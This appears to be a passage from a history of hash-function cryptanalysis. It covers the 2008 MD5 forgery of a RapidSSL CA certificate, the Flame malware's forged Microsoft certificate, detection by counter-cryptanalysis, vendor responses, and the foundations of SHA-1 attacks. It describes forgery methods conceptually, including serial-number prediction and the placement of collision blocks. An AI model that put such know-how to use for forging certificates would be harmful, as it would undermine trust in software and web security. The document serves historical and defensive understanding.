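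Predicting the serial number took more work. Each certificate the team bought revealed the counter's current value and raised it by one, but other customers' purchases raised it too. RapidSSL usually issued between 800 and 1,000 certificates from Thursday night to Sunday night. The team planned to buy a certificate at the start of the weekend, note its number S, and compute a collision for a certificate numbered S + 1,000 and issued at a fixed time on Sunday night. The team could raise the counter but not lower it, so the target had to be slightly above the number that ordinary sales would reach. A few hours before the deadline, the team would start buying certificates to close the gap, aiming to reach S + 999 about 30 seconds before sending the crafted request.

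### Making the collision short and fast

A 2,048-bit key has room for only three near-collision blocks. The 2007 method could in principle meet that limit by rejecting birthday matches until one left a simple enough difference. Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues calculated that this would take about 2^57 evaluations, or 50 days on the cluster available to them. They needed to finish within a few days, before their forecast of the serial number became useless.

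The first of their two changes was to use a larger family of differential paths, which let a pair of blocks remove several extra differences in register b along with the one shared by b, c and d. Such blocks took about a thousand times as much work to find. This was practical because finding blocks had previously been a small part of the total work.

The second change loosened the birthday search. Because the new blocks could handle some extra differences in b, δb and δc no longer had to agree in all 32 bits. The team required agreement in only the lowest eight, which cut the search from 96 bits to 72. A looser search finds matches sooner, but it leaves more complicated differences, most of which need more than three blocks. The search therefore has to go through many matches, and to find them it keeps a record of past attempts, which takes up memory. Dropping the requirement on the last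 eight bits as well would have reduced the work to about 2^48 but needed 231 GB, and the machines had about 30 GB in total.

| Chosen-prefix collision for MD5 | Near-collision blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain birthday search | None | 2^64 |
| 2007 method | 8 in the published example | About 2^50 |
| 2007 method, held to a short collision | 3 | About 2^57 |
| 2009 method, held to a short collision | 3 | About 2^49 |
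| 2009 method, optimised for speed | Any number | About 2^39 |

The figure of 2^49 assumes plenty of memory. Sotirov and colleagues estimated that their own collision, made with 30 GB, took between 2^51 and 2^52. If the length of the collision doesn't matter, for instance because it goes into a large program file, a forger can use the method in the last row of the table, which takes about 2,000 times less work than in 2007.

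### Where the blocks went

The two certificates needed different values for the CA flag, the field that shows whether a certificate belongs to a CA. This flag normally comes after the key, and everything after the collision has to be identical in both certificates, so the team could not put the collision in both keys, as in 2005 and 2007. In the forged certificate, the key and the flag had to come before the collision.

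The team made room by giving its website a very long name, which began "i.broke.the.internet". RapidSSL copied that name into the certificate twice. In the forged certificate, the same stretch of bytes held a short name, its own key and the flag "CA = TRUE".

| Bytes | Website certificate, signed by RapidSSL | Forged CA certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–499 | Serial number, dates, names, first 26 bytes of the key | Serial number, dates, names, a complete 1,024-bit key, "CA = TRUE", start of a comment |
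| 500–511 | Birthday bits, inside the key | Birthday bits, inside the comment |
| 512–703 | Three near-collision blocks, inside the key | Three near-collision blocks, inside the comment |
| 704–729 | Last 26 bytes of the key | The same bytes, inside the comment |
| 730–926 | Remaining fields, including "CA = FALSE" | The same bytes, inside the comment |

The comment is an old extension that Netscape, an early browser maker, had defined for free text, and browsers ignore it. The team called its contents a "tumor" because these 427 bytes had no function in the forged certificate. They included RapidSSL's "CA = FALSE", which had no effect because software read it as part of the comment. The format officially allows only plain text in this field, and a strict checking program would have reported an error, but the major browsers did not.

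RapidSSL required each applicant to sign the request with the matching private key, so the team had to know the prime factors of the 256-byte number in the website's public key. The random padding, birthday bits and collision blocks fixed the first 230 bytes. To find the other 26, the team picked a random 224-bit number q and checked whether any 256-byte number beginning with the fixed bytes was a multiple of q. About one q in 65,000 passes this test. The team repeated the search until both q and the quotient were prime, which took a few minutes on a PC. The 2005 construction had been harder because the same ending had to complete two different keys.

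### Four weekends

Lenstra's laboratory at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, had a cluster of more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. Their processors suit the simple, repetitive arithmetic of a birthday search, at which one console matched about 40 ordinary processor cores. The search took about 18 hours on the cluster. Finding the three near-collision blocks took another 3 to 10 hours on a good PC, and the consoles could start on the next collision in the meantime. The team could therefore prepare up to three collisions in a weekend, each for a different serial number.

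The team's attempts on the first three weekends failed. RapidSSL signed some of the certificates a second too late, and sometimes another customer got the serial number the team wanted. The fourth attempt succeeded early on Monday 3 November 2008, Greenwich time. A log in Sotirov and colleagues' slides shows the serial number counter at 643004 at 7:42:02 and at 643014 at 7:51:29. The crafted request went through at 7:52:02 and received number 643015, as planned.

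The certificates cost $657 in total. RapidSSL charged $45 for a renewal and allowed 20 free reissues, each of which also advanced the counter, so advancing it by one could cost as little as $2.25. The computation would have cost an estimated $20,000 on Amazon's rented computers, or perhaps $2,000 with optimisations, according to the slides. Stevens later said that with terabytes of disk space, the improved attack would run in a day on twenty consoles.

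RapidSSL had signed a harmless certificate for a real website. The team copied the signature onto the second certificate, which RapidSSL had never seen. With that certificate's private key, the team could sign a certificate for any website, using any hash function.

A forged certificate is useful only to someone who can also intercept a victim's connection, which was not difficult in 2008. An attacker could run an insecure wireless network, or exploit a flaw that Dan Kaminsky had found that year in the domain name system, which translates site names into network addresses. At the talk in Berlin on 30 December, the team invited the audience to join its wireless network and visit any secure site. The sites looked normal in the browser if visitors had first set their computers' clocks back to August 2004.

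### Precautions and lawyers

As a safeguard, the team made the forged CA certificate valid for only about a month around August 2004, when Wang's team announced the first MD5 collisions. A browser on a computer with the right date would therefore reject it as expired, even if somebody stole the private key. A criminal could have chosen any dates. The team also kept the private key secret and held back its improved method.

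The team was more worried about being stopped from speaking. The conference programme originally listed the talk as "Making the theoretical possible", with a subtitle about attacking internet infrastructure and no mention of MD5. Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, learned of the attack in advance but had to sign non-disclosure agreements, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, negotiated for the team. Someone replying to Mielke's *25C3* (2008), a Linux mailing list post, quoted a Washington Post report in which Appelbaum said the group's lawyers had advised against warning VeriSign. They feared the company could persuade a judge to forbid the talk in the interest of public safety.

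A VeriSign spokeswoman later told InternetNews.com, for the article *Certificate Flaw May Threaten Secure Web Sites*, that the company was disappointed not to have learned of the findings before the public did. Sotirov disputed a similar statement by VeriSign's vice president Tim Callan. In a reply that the security blog Liquidmatrix reprinted, he wrote that the team had contacted VeriSign before the talk, had strongly advised it to stop using MD5 and had been able to review the company's plans. He suspected a misunderstanding between VeriSign's engineers and its marketing department.

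Both accounts may be partly right. Microsoft acted as an intermediary between the team and the CAs, and Softpedia's *MD5 Hashing Algorithm Hole Not a Microsoft Product Vulnerability* quotes a Microsoft manager saying the company had spent Christmas warning several of them. The researchers admitted in their 2009 paper that they had concealed their identities for fear of an injunction. VeriSign could therefore have received an urgent warning about MD5 without knowing who the researchers were or exactly what they had broken.

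Callan said that VeriSign would not have used legal means to prevent disclosure, but the team could not have known that in November. In *Companies, Courts, and Computer Security*, Bellovin (2008) thought their fear was reasonable because other researchers had run into legal trouble. He argued that if honest researchers are afraid to look for flaws in working systems, only criminals will look for them. Stevens and colleagues regretted the secrecy, which they said had prevented an exchange of information that would have helped everyone involved.

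The team published the method on 11 March 2009, after giving the CAs time to change their procedures, and released its software that June. It had estimated that skilled researchers with experience in the field would need at least a month to repeat the work from what was already public. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, wrote on the day of the talk that if the six CAs stopped signing with MD5 before the details came out, nobody else would be able to use the attack on them.

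### The first days

Callan told Network World, in an article that IT World Canada ran as *Rogue SSL certificate exploit puts VeriSign on the spot*, that VeriSign's RapidSSL had switched from MD5 to SHA-1 four hours after the demonstration. The company's statement, which Rescorla forwarded to a cryptography mailing list that evening, was more limited than some later accounts. It said that RapidSSL had stopped using MD5 and that the attack no longer worked against any VeriSign certificate. VeriSign would remove MD5 from the rest of its customers' certificates by the end of January 2009, as already planned, and offered to replace any MD5 certificate free of charge.

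By 2 January 2009, TC TrustCenter had replied that the attack did not apply to it because it used random serial numbers and no longer processed online requests automatically. It said it had started to replace its MD5 certificates anyway. RapidSSL, by far the largest issuer of MD5 certificates, moved to a better alternative within hours of the talk, but not every service run by VeriSign and TrustCenter did, although Stevens later wrote that all the affected CAs had.

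The makers of software that checked certificates mostly reassured their users. In its advisory of 30 December, Microsoft (2008) said that the research did not significantly increase the risk to customers, because the team had not published the method. Van Horenbeeck (2008), in *Information on Microsoft Security Advisory 961509*, added that attacks on MD5 "were never considered to be very practical". Yet Microsoft's *Information regarding MD5 collisions problem* (2008), published the same day, said that the company had already banned MD5 from its own new code because of the function's serious weaknesses, and urged developers to avoid SHA-1 as well.

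On 30 December, Mozilla's Nightingale (2008) wrote in *MD5 Weaknesses Could Lead to Certificate Forgery* that this was not an attack on a Mozilla product and that he knew of no real attacks of this kind. Mozilla was working with the affected CAs on their issuing procedures. Nightingale advised users to be careful with sites that asked for sensitive information, especially on public connections, though a careful user would have seen nothing wrong. CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, wrote more bluntly that it knew of no practical solution and told people not to use MD5. Cisco warned in mid-January that some of its products might be vulnerable.

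In *Forging SSL Certificates*, Schneier admired the research but wrote "This isn't a big deal", because he thought secure web connections already provided little real security. But Paul Kocher, who had helped write the standard for those connections, found the attack disturbing because it broke the trust they depended on.

Callan defended the delay by saying that certificates served hundreds of thousands of people, if not millions, and that a change of this size took years. He also said MD5 was "not a failed algorithm", only less defensible than others. Bellovin was willing to allow a year for planning and another for making the change, but more than four years had passed since Wang's collisions. The change was also easy because every browser already supported SHA-1. Moving to SHA-256 would have been much harder.

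VeriSign changed RapidSSL's hash function in four hours, which supports Bellovin. If the change was that quick, technical difficulty does not explain why VeriSign had not made it in 2006 or 2007. But VeriSign was weeks away from finishing a planned change and had probably heard a warning over Christmas, so it may already have done most of the work. It is hard to tell how long the change would have taken without that preparation.

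### Signatures that browsers still accepted

These measures applied only to new signatures. Browsers continued to accept old ones, and Mozilla and Microsoft did not remove MD5 from Firefox and Windows until years later. Sotirov and colleagues mentioned that a browser could block MD5 certificates or warn users about them, but they called blocking "rather drastic".

The researchers were also undecided about whether CAs should revoke the MD5 certificates already in use. The principle of the attack had been public since May 2007, so one could argue for revoking every MD5 certificate issued after that date, and for revoking older ones too, since a forger can write any date into a certificate. But it was unlikely that anybody had already carried out the attack, and replacing thousands of certificates was expensive. The researchers told website owners with MD5 certificates that they did not need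 to do anything, because an honestly obtained certificate was still safe for its owner.

Network operators argued about VeriSign's free replacement of MD5-signed certificates in *Security team successfully cracks SSL using 200 PS3's and MD5*, a mailing list discussion. One said that replacing old certificates accomplished nothing, because the CA had already stopped signing with MD5 and no forger would hand in a forged certificate. Another answered that each replacement would make it easier for browsers to drop MD5. The first was right about the attack the team had just shown, but replacement still mattered because a browser maker can refuse a hash function only when few legitimate sites still depend on it.

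Industry rules already barred CAs from using MD5 for Extended Validation certificates, which browsers marked more prominently than ordinary ones. A forger could still present an ordinary certificate for a bank that had an Extended Validation one, so the rule protected the bank's customers only if they noticed that the marking was missing.

Revocation was also open to abuse. CAs revoke certificates by serial number, so a forger could give a rogue certificate the same number as a competitor's real one. Once the forgery became public, the CA would have to revoke that number, which would also revoke the competitor's certificate.

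### MD5 or the serial numbers?

RapidSSL could have defeated the attack without replacing MD5. A forger has to guess the serial number before starting the collision search. If the CA adds r random bits to the number after approving the request, a prepared collision has a 1 in 2^r chance of matching. With 20 random bits in a field that can hold 160, the team would have needed about a million collisions on average, each taking nearly a day on the consoles. A random delay before signing would also have made the start of the validity period harder to predict. CERIAS, the security research centre at Purdue University, recommended both measures to any CA that had to keep MD5, but described them as stop-gaps.

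RapidSSL had other weaknesses. It did not look into unusual series of requests, although the team bought about 100 certificates in one weekend in September. Its root certificate also set no limit on the length of certificate chains. If the limit had allowed only certificates for end users, browsers that checked it would have rejected anything signed by the forged CA. But the team could then have forged a certificate for one valuable website. That forgery would have been harder to detect, because the collision could have been inside its key, with no suspicious comment.

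Sequential serial numbers would have been harmless with a sound hash function, and even with SHA-1 as it stood in 2008. The best estimate for a chosen-prefix collision on SHA-1 was then just under 2^80 operations, far beyond anyone's means. The attack needed both MD5 and predictable serial numbers. TrustCenter also signed with MD5, but it was safe from the attack because its serial numbers were not sequential. This was partly luck, as Sotirov and colleagues suspected that most CAs with random serial numbers had adopted them for reasons unrelated to collisions.

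MD5 was still the more serious of the two faults. A browser can reject any certificate with an MD5 signature, but it cannot determine from one certificate whether the CA chose the serial number at random, so it would have to rely on the procedures of every CA on its list. A random serial number also works as a defence only because it puts something unpredictable near the beginning of the signed data, and a company that signs other people's programs or documents with MD5 may add nothing unpredictable. Stevens and colleagues had already written in 2007 that trust in certificates should not depend on "such secondary and circumstantial aspects".

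Random serial numbers were still worth adopting for CAs that had left MD5. Most of these CAs were moving to SHA-1, which already had a theoretical attack against it, and unpredictable serial numbers would give them some protection if chosen-prefix collisions for SHA-1 ever became practical.

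## Flame and the end of MD5 certificates, 2009 to 2013

The researchers who forged a certificate authority (CA) in 2008 could not rule out that somebody had already used MD5 collisions in secret. The first known malicious use came to light in 2012. On 28 May the security company Kaspersky Lab, the research group CrySyS Lab in Budapest and Iran's computer emergency team announced that they had found Flame, a program that spied on Windows computers. Its makers had used a chosen-prefix collision to forge a Microsoft certificate, so Windows accepted Flame as a security update. They apparently forged the certificate in February 2010, although Microsoft had barred CAs from signing with MD5 from 15 January 2009, according to CWI, the Dutch research institute where Marc Stevens worked.

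### A false Windows Update

Flame logged keystrokes, Skype conversations and network traffic, recorded the screen, microphone and webcam, and collected documents. It was about 20 MB and had up to 20 plug-ins, which its operators could choose for each victim. Fillinger and Stevens report in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that most infections were in Iran and that the targets included government-related organisations, companies, educational institutions and individuals. Kaspersky said Flame had been active since 2010 or earlier, and CrySyS thought an early version might have existed in 2007. The operators seem to have picked their victims one by one, which may be why nobody noticed Flame for years.

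From one infected computer, Flame could spread to others on the same local network:

1. Windows computers can ask the network for a proxy, a machine that passes on their web traffic. The infected computer answered and offered itself as the proxy for Windows Update.
2. When another computer looked for updates, Flame made it fall back from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one.
3. Flame then sent that computer a program disguised as a security update.
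4. Windows checked the program's signature, followed the chain of certificates up to a Microsoft root, and installed it.

Once the connection was unencrypted, only the signature could have stopped the false update.

### Licences that could sign programs

The certificate behind that signature came from the licensing system for Terminal Server, a Microsoft product that lets many people use one Windows machine remotely. A company that ran it had to activate a licence server over the internet. The server sent Microsoft a public key, and an automatic system sent back a certificate meant only for licensing.

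Microsoft had built this system on the CAs it used for more important things. The chain ran from the customer's certificate through a CA called Microsoft LSRA PA and two more licensing CAs to the Microsoft Root Authority, which every copy of Windows trusted. The customer's certificate had no field limiting its use, so it inherited permission to sign programs from the CA above it. It also had an MD5 signature.

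Each licence certificate had an extension named "Microsoft Hydra", which Microsoft had marked as critical. Certificate rules require software to reject a certificate with a critical extension it cannot process, and the general certificate-checking code in Windows could not process Hydra. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes how Windows Vista and later versions therefore rejected programs signed with a licence certificate, while older versions accepted them.

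So anybody with an activated licence server could, without any cryptanalysis, sign a program that Windows XP would accept as Microsoft's own. Mike Reavey of Microsoft's security response centre admitted this on 4 June and warned that other attackers might try it (Reavey (2012), in *Security Advisory 2718704*). Stevens's papers list Vista as vulnerable to this simpler attack too, but Microsoft's own description of how Vista treats critical extensions is probably more reliable.

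Flame's makers needed a Microsoft signature on a certificate without the Hydra extension, because a certificate with it would not work on every version of Windows. Microsoft's system always included the extension, so they had to use a collision.

### Where the extension went

The forged certificate named its holder simply as "MS" and was valid from 19 February 2010 to 19 February 2012. To Windows it seemed to have no extensions at all. It did have an 887-byte "issuer unique identifier", an obsolete field that Microsoft's software ignored. Microsoft's engineers expected random data there and found parts of another certificate. Comparing the field with the colliding blocks that Fillinger and Stevens later published shows how the forgers had filled it:

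| Bytes of the field | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The end of the data from the birthday search |
| 11–266 | Four pairs' worth of near-collision blocks, one block from each pair |
| 267–280 | The end of the harmless certificate's public key |
| 281–886 | The harmless certificate's extensions, including Hydra |

The 2008 team had used an old Netscape comment in the same way. The public key fragment in bytes 267 to 280 shows that the collision was inside the harmless certificate's key, as in 2008.

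### One particular millisecond

As in 2008, the attackers had to predict the serial number. The licensing CA built each one from a fixed index, a running count of certificates, and the number of milliseconds since its computer last started. Anyone could learn the current values by requesting a certificate.

An attacker could forecast the count and push it up to the right value, as the 2008 team had done with RapidSSL's counter. Alexander Sotirov, a member of that team, found a few of these certificates in copies of Windows settings that people had posted on the web. Their serial numbers imply that the count rose by about 3,600 a day between July 2010 and January 2011.

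Timing was much harder than in the 2008 attack, when the team had a one-second window at RapidSSL. Flame's makers had to get their request processed in one particular millisecond, even though network delays and the load on Microsoft's server varied. A request that arrived a millisecond late received a different serial number.

Predicting the serial numbers was harder than Microsoft suggested when it wrote that attackers could do so "with high probability". Sotirov estimated that the attack probably cost 10 to 100 times as much as the one on RapidSSL, because it would have needed many attempts. Nobody outside the operation knows how the attackers managed it, but Sotirov wondered whether they had a faster way of making collisions, a larger cluster, or a machine close to Microsoft's server, where delays would vary less.

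### Recognising a collision from one file

Proving a collision normally takes two files, but only the forged certificate and the chain above it were circulating. The harmless certificate that Microsoft had signed has never been found. In its first statement, on 3 June, Microsoft said only that attackers had exploited "an older cryptography algorithm". Cryptographers guessed that this meant MD5, and some enthusiasts asked Stevens whether he could check.

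Marc Stevens had written a program in 2008 that could detect a collision attack from a single file. It took 0.03 seconds to find four near-collision blocks in the forged certificate. *Counter-Cryptanalysis* (Stevens, 2013) explains the method, which relies on two weaknesses of collision attacks. Only a few differences between message blocks are known to lead to a practical attack. Every published attack also has a step where the difference between the two computations is very simple: either all the registers agree or, in MD5, all four differ only in the top bit. Wang's differential path, for example, has the second pattern from step 39 to step 48.

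The program goes through the file block by block. To test for Wang's attack, it does the following:

1. It runs MD5 on the block as usual and notes the four registers after step 44.
2. It adds 2^31 to X[4] and X[14] and 2^15 to X[11], and flips the top bit of each register. If the guess is right, it now has the corresponding block of the missing file and that file's registers after the same step.
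3. From there it runs the missing computation forwards to step 64 and backwards to the start. It can go backwards because anyone who knows the message words can undo a step of MD5.
4. It adds the starting values to the final ones, as MD5 does, and compares the resulting state with the state of the real file.

If the two states are equal, the block is the last one of a collision. If the file did not come from a collision attack or the guess is wrong, the calculated state is effectively random and has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching. Stevens listed 222 guesses to try for MD5. Checking a file therefore takes about 224 times as long as hashing it, and the chance of a false alarm on any block is about 1 in 10^36. A successful test also reveals the missing file's state just before its last colliding block, so the program can look for the previous colliding block in the same way.

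The method cannot recover anything that came before the colliding blocks, so the name and serial number in the harmless certificate remain unknown. It also depends on its list of guessed message differences. Flame's makers devised their own attack but kept Wang's message differences from 2004, which were on the list. If they had used new ones, the program might have reported nothing.

Stevens called the approach counter-cryptanalysis and meant it to block forged signatures as well as investigate them. A program that runs this check can keep accepting honest MD5 signatures and reject only those made with a known type of collision. The check also works on SHA-1, for which Stevens proposed 14 guesses before anyone had found a SHA-1 collision. The version-control system Git later adopted a form of it. Fillinger and Stevens wrote that detection is not a permanent solution and cannot replace moving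 to a stronger hash function.

### An unpublished attack

Stevens had expected to find his own method in the Flame certificate. His team had released its software, HashClash, in June 2009, believing that CAs could no longer sign with MD5, and anybody could have downloaded it. But the certificate's differential paths were unlike those that HashClash produced.

Flame's message differences were the clearest sign that its collision attack differed from the chosen-prefix attack of 2007. In the 2007 attack, the two blocks of a pair differed only in the word X[11]. In all four of Flame's pairs, they differed in X[4], X[11] and X[14], as in Wang's attack. The first and third pairs used the differences from Wang's first block, and the second and fourth used those from her second.

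The beginnings of the paths were odder. In all four pairs, every one of the 32 bits in the newest register differed between the two messages after step 6. This doesn't help the search for colliding blocks, because each differing bit adds constraints. The paths left only four to eight bits free out of the 160 in five successive registers around that point. Stevens concluded that the attackers did this to make the paths easier to construct. They seem to have fixed the long middle section of each path and searched for a way to connect a random beginning to it. A register in which every bit differs offers the most ways to connect the two.

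Flame's method of building differential paths imposed more conditions than necessary. Its first path had 328 conditions on bits in the first 24 steps, while HashClash found a replacement with 266. When Stevens limited HashClash to about 15 seconds on a desktop processor, it still found a path with about 276.

The attackers wrote their own program, which was inferior to one that became freely available in June 2009. Stevens guessed that they had started before then, but after the first chosen-prefix attack was published in 2007. This is plausible, but it assumes that they would have used the better program if it had been available. They may have preferred their own software for other reasons.

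### What the attack cost

Max Fillinger took up the reconstruction in a master's thesis supervised by Stevens, and the two then extended it. They had only the four pairs of blocks to work from. They used the differences that each pair had cancelled to work out which differences it could have cancelled, and from that they inferred what the attackers must have been looking for in the birthday search.

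A later reconstruction found that the first two block pairs removed almost all the differences in register c and let those in register b change more or less at random. The last two pairs removed the differences in b and those left in c. In 2013, Stevens had assumed that each pair had to produce exact values in every register, so he estimated that the second pair took about twenty times as much computation as the reconstruction indicates.

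| Chosen-prefix collision with four pairs of blocks | Cost in MD5 evaluations |
|---|---|
| Published attack of 2009 | 2^44.55 |
| Flame's attack, lower bound | 2^46.6 |
| Flame's attack, closest fit to the recovered blocks | 2^49.3 |

The closest fit requires about 27 times as much computation as the published attack, or roughly 40,000 hours on one processor core. That is three days on 560 cores, which Fillinger and Stevens considered large but within reach of an academic research group. More than 99% of the computation is in the birthday search, which may have been deliberate. In *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware*, Fillinger (2013) thought it likely that the attackers had designed their method for massively parallel hardware such as graphics processors, which suit a birthday search better than the search for near-collision blocks. On such hardware, Flame's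 attack might have been faster than the published one despite requiring more computation.

These figures are less certain than they look because they assume that the reconstruction, which is based on a single collision, is correct. Even the lower bound holds only for the family of paths that Fillinger and Stevens inferred.

The reconstruction also suggested that the attackers were less skilled than Stevens had first thought. In June 2012 he said that the design had required "world-class cryptanalysis". After studying it in detail, he and Fillinger still thought that it took significant expertise, but they saw no sign of techniques better than the published ones, and several parts were worse. The makers apparently wanted something that worked and had enough computers not to care about efficiency. However, an anonymous reviewer of the paper pointed out that a plain birthday search, at about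 2^65 evaluations, would have made the new method unnecessary. That search would have taken some 48,000 times as much computation as the closest fit, and presumably the attackers could not do it in a reasonable time.

The collision does not identify Flame's makers, because anyone with good cryptanalysts and a few hundred processor cores could have produced it. Judging from the program as a whole, Kaspersky and CrySyS were nearly certain that one or more states had developed Flame. In June 2012 *The Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials and experts, reported that it was a joint American and Israeli operation. Fillinger and Stevens treat this as an allegation.

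### Microsoft's response in June 2012

On Sunday 3 June, six days after Flame was made public, Microsoft (2012) issued an emergency update for every supported version of Windows. The update withdrew trust from three licensing CA certificates, which invalidated every certificate issued under them, including Flame's and all the legitimate licence certificates that could sign programs on Windows XP. Existing licences continued to work.

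Microsoft then repaired Windows Update itself. Reavey explained on 4 June that the company would wait until most customers had installed the first update, so that the second would not interfere with it. Microsoft began the second stage on 6 June (Microsoft, 2012). SecurityWeek reported that the update program would now trust only files signed under a new certificate that Microsoft used for nothing else, and that Microsoft had strengthened the connection to its servers in a similar way.

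Many companies distribute updates from their own servers, and on 8 June Microsoft released a matching change for those servers. Some administrators commenting on the announcement, Microsoft's *Further Hardening of WSUS Now Available* (2012), complained of crashes, corrupted databases and servers that they had to rebuild. Anonymous comments don't show how common these problems were, but they fit Fillinger and Stevens's remark that changes forced by an attack have to overcome large obstacles in a short time and tend to be less successful than precautions.

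On 12 June Microsoft gave Windows Vista and Windows 7 a way to check daily for certificates they should no longer trust. Until then, withdrawing trust had required a manual update. Microsoft's *Certificate Trust List update and the June 2012 bulletins* (2012) also announced that, starting in August, Windows would reject RSA keys shorter than 1,024 bits. In July, according to Microsoft's *Unauthorized Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2012), the company withdrew trust from several more of its own CAs because it had not stored them as securely as it recommended, although it knew of no misuse.

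Microsoft gave the licensing service a new certificate chain with a separate root that Windows computers did not trust, and the new certificates could not be used to sign programs. The chain's signatures used SHA-1, which Microsoft had told developers in 2008 to avoid. The risk was small because the root was untrusted, so a forger who found a SHA-1 collision could have faked a licence but not a Windows update.

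Microsoft thanked David Molnar, among others, for helping with the investigation. He was one of the two people who had first thought of forging a CA certificate in 2008.

### When Windows stopped accepting MD5

Microsoft almost certainly knew of the danger. Fillinger and Stevens write that it had worked hard since at least 2008 to move its new signatures to better hash functions. It had also required other CAs to stop using MD5 in order to stay on Windows' list of trusted CAs. But it overlooked the licensing service, which nobody thought of as a CA that could endanger Windows. CWI called this an important oversight and noted that any knowledgeable attacker could have exploited it from June 2009.

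Refusing MD5 signatures in Windows would have worked even for a signer that Microsoft had forgotten, and it would have protected more people than changing the licensing service's hash function. Switching the service to SHA-1 would have prevented the collision, but Windows XP would still have accepted programs signed with an ordinary licence certificate. Those certificates also had MD5 signatures, so if Windows XP had refused MD5, it would have rejected both them and Flame's certificate.

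Microsoft made that change in February 2014.

| Date | Change | After the first MD5 collision (August 2004) | After the forged CA (December 2008) | Relative to Flame's discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Microsoft bars CAs on its list from signing with MD5 | 4 years 5 months | 16 days | Before |
| 2011 | The CA/Browser Forum, a body of CAs and browser makers, bars MD5 in its basic rules for CAs | About 7 years | About 3 years | Before |
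| June 2012 | Microsoft replaces the licensing service's MD5 certificates | 7 years 10 months | 3 years 5 months | After |
| February 2014 | Windows refuses MD5 certificates for websites, programs and time stamps | 9 years 6 months | 5 years 2 months | After |

The forged CA of 2008 led Microsoft to ban signing with MD5 within about two weeks. Windows went on accepting MD5 signatures for another five years, until 20 months after Flame became public. This timing suggests that Flame contributed to the change, but it does not prove that Microsoft would otherwise have waited longer.

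Even then, Microsoft blocked MD5 certificates only for those three uses, and it let programs signed before March 2009 continue to work. This exception helped people who depended on old software that its makers might never sign again. It also meant that Windows still needed MD5 code to decide which programs to trust, almost ten years after Wang's first collisions.

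## The attack on SHA-1, from estimate to collision, 2005 to 2017

Most certificate authorities (CAs) that gave up MD5 moved to SHA-1, although Xiaoyun Wang's team had announced an attack on SHA-1 in February 2005. The attack remained theoretical for twelve years. Cryptographers agreed on the general method but kept revising their estimates of how much computation it needed. On 23 February 2017, Marc Stevens and his colleagues at the Dutch institute CWI and at Google announced the first SHA-1 collision.

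### How SHA-1 differs from MD5

The US National Security Agency designed SHA-1 along the same lines as MD5. The compression function keeps its 160-bit state in five 32-bit registers and runs 80 steps, in four rounds of 20. If W[i] is the message word that step i adds and K is a constant for the round, then

A[i] = (A[i−1] <<< 5) + Φ(A[i−2], A[i−3] >>> 2, A[i−4] >>> 2) + (A[i−5] >>> 2) + W[i] + K

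In round 1, Φ is a switch, as in MD5. In rounds 2 and 4 it is the XOR of its inputs, and in round 3 each output bit takes the value that at least two of the three corresponding input bits share.

What matters most to an attacker is where the message words come from. MD5 uses each of its 16 words four times, unchanged. SHA-1 uses the 16 words once, in steps 1 to 16, and then calculates 64 more from them:

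W[i] = (W[i−3] XOR W[i−8] XOR W[i−14] XOR W[i−16]) <<< 1

SHA-1's message expansion prevents an attacker from confining a change to a few steps, as Wang's attack on MD5 did. That attack altered three message words, which MD5 uses in only 12 of its 64 steps and in none of steps 27 to 34. In SHA-1, flipping bit 0 of W[16] also flips bit 1 of W[19], bit 2 of W[22], bit 1 of W[24], bit 3 of W[25] and many later bits. Any 16 consecutive words determine all 80, so two different blocks can never have the same words for 16 steps in a row.

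The rotation at the end of the formula makes SHA-1 much harder to attack. NIST's first version of the function, from 1993 and now known as SHA-0, lacked it. Without the rotation, each of the 32 bit positions expands separately, and an attacker can search all 2^16 patterns for one position. The rotation moves changes from one position to another, which raises the number of patterns to 2^512. According to *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017), the best attack on SHA-0 takes about 2^33.6 evaluations, while the paper's own SHA-1 collision took about 2^63.1, some 760 million times as many.

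### Local collisions and disturbance vectors

An attack on SHA-1 has to cancel each difference soon after it appears, because new ones keep appearing. Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux showed how to do this in a 1998 attack on SHA-0. The attacker changes one bit of a message word, which changes one bit of a register value. The attacker then changes bits in the next five words to cancel the effects of that change until the value drops out of the calculation. Cryptographers call these six steps a local collision. The table shows one that starts at bit 1, with bits numbered from 0 to 31.

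| Step | Where A[i] enters the calculation | Bit to change in the message word |
|---|---|---|
| i | This step creates the difference in A[i] | 1 |
| i + 1 | Rotated left by 5 | 6 |
| i + 2 | First input of Φ | 1 |
| i + 3 | Second input of Φ, rotated right by 2 | 31 |
| i + 4 | Third input of Φ, rotated right by 2 | 31 |
| i + 5 | Added directly, rotated right by 2 | 31 |

Attackers prefer to start a local collision at bit 1 because the last three corrections then fall on the top bit, where two differences cancel whatever their signs. In the XOR rounds, that leaves two conditions. The first change must not carry into the next bit, and Φ's output difference at step i + 2 must have the opposite sign to its correction. A local collision that starts at another bit usually has four conditions, so its chance of success is 1 in 16 instead of 1 in 4.

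The attacker cannot place local collisions freely, since the message expansion fixes 64 of the 80 words. The attacker therefore chooses starting points that themselves form a correctly expanded message, called a disturbance vector. Each 1 bit marks the start of a local collision. The corrections are copies of this vector, delayed by one to five steps and rotated. Message expansion consists only of XORs and rotations, so these copies and their combination are also correctly expanded. The attacker looks for a vector with as few 1 bits as possible after round 1, because each of those bits adds conditions that the attack must meet by chance.

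Earlier researchers had restricted this search by requiring every local collision to begin no earlier than the first step and finish by the last, and by not starting two at the same bit in consecutive steps of round 1. Wang, Yin and Yu dropped all three restrictions in *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (2005). For a version of SHA-1 cut to 53 steps, this lowered the number of local collisions after round 1 from 42 to 7. For all 80 steps, the lowest number was 25. Each local collision adds roughly three conditions, so an attack with fewer than 27 of them is faster than the birthday bound of 2^80.

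In exchange, Wang's team had to deal with a disorderly first round, full of overlapping and incomplete local collisions. It helped that an attacker chooses W[1] to W[16] directly. The switch in round 1 can also pass on, reverse or discard a difference, and a carry can spread a one-bit difference to several bits. Wang's team used these effects to work out by hand an irregular differential path from two equal states into the regular pattern of local collisions. Cryptographers call this opening the non-linear path, because the rest of the attack treats SHA-1 as if it consisted only of XORs and rotations.

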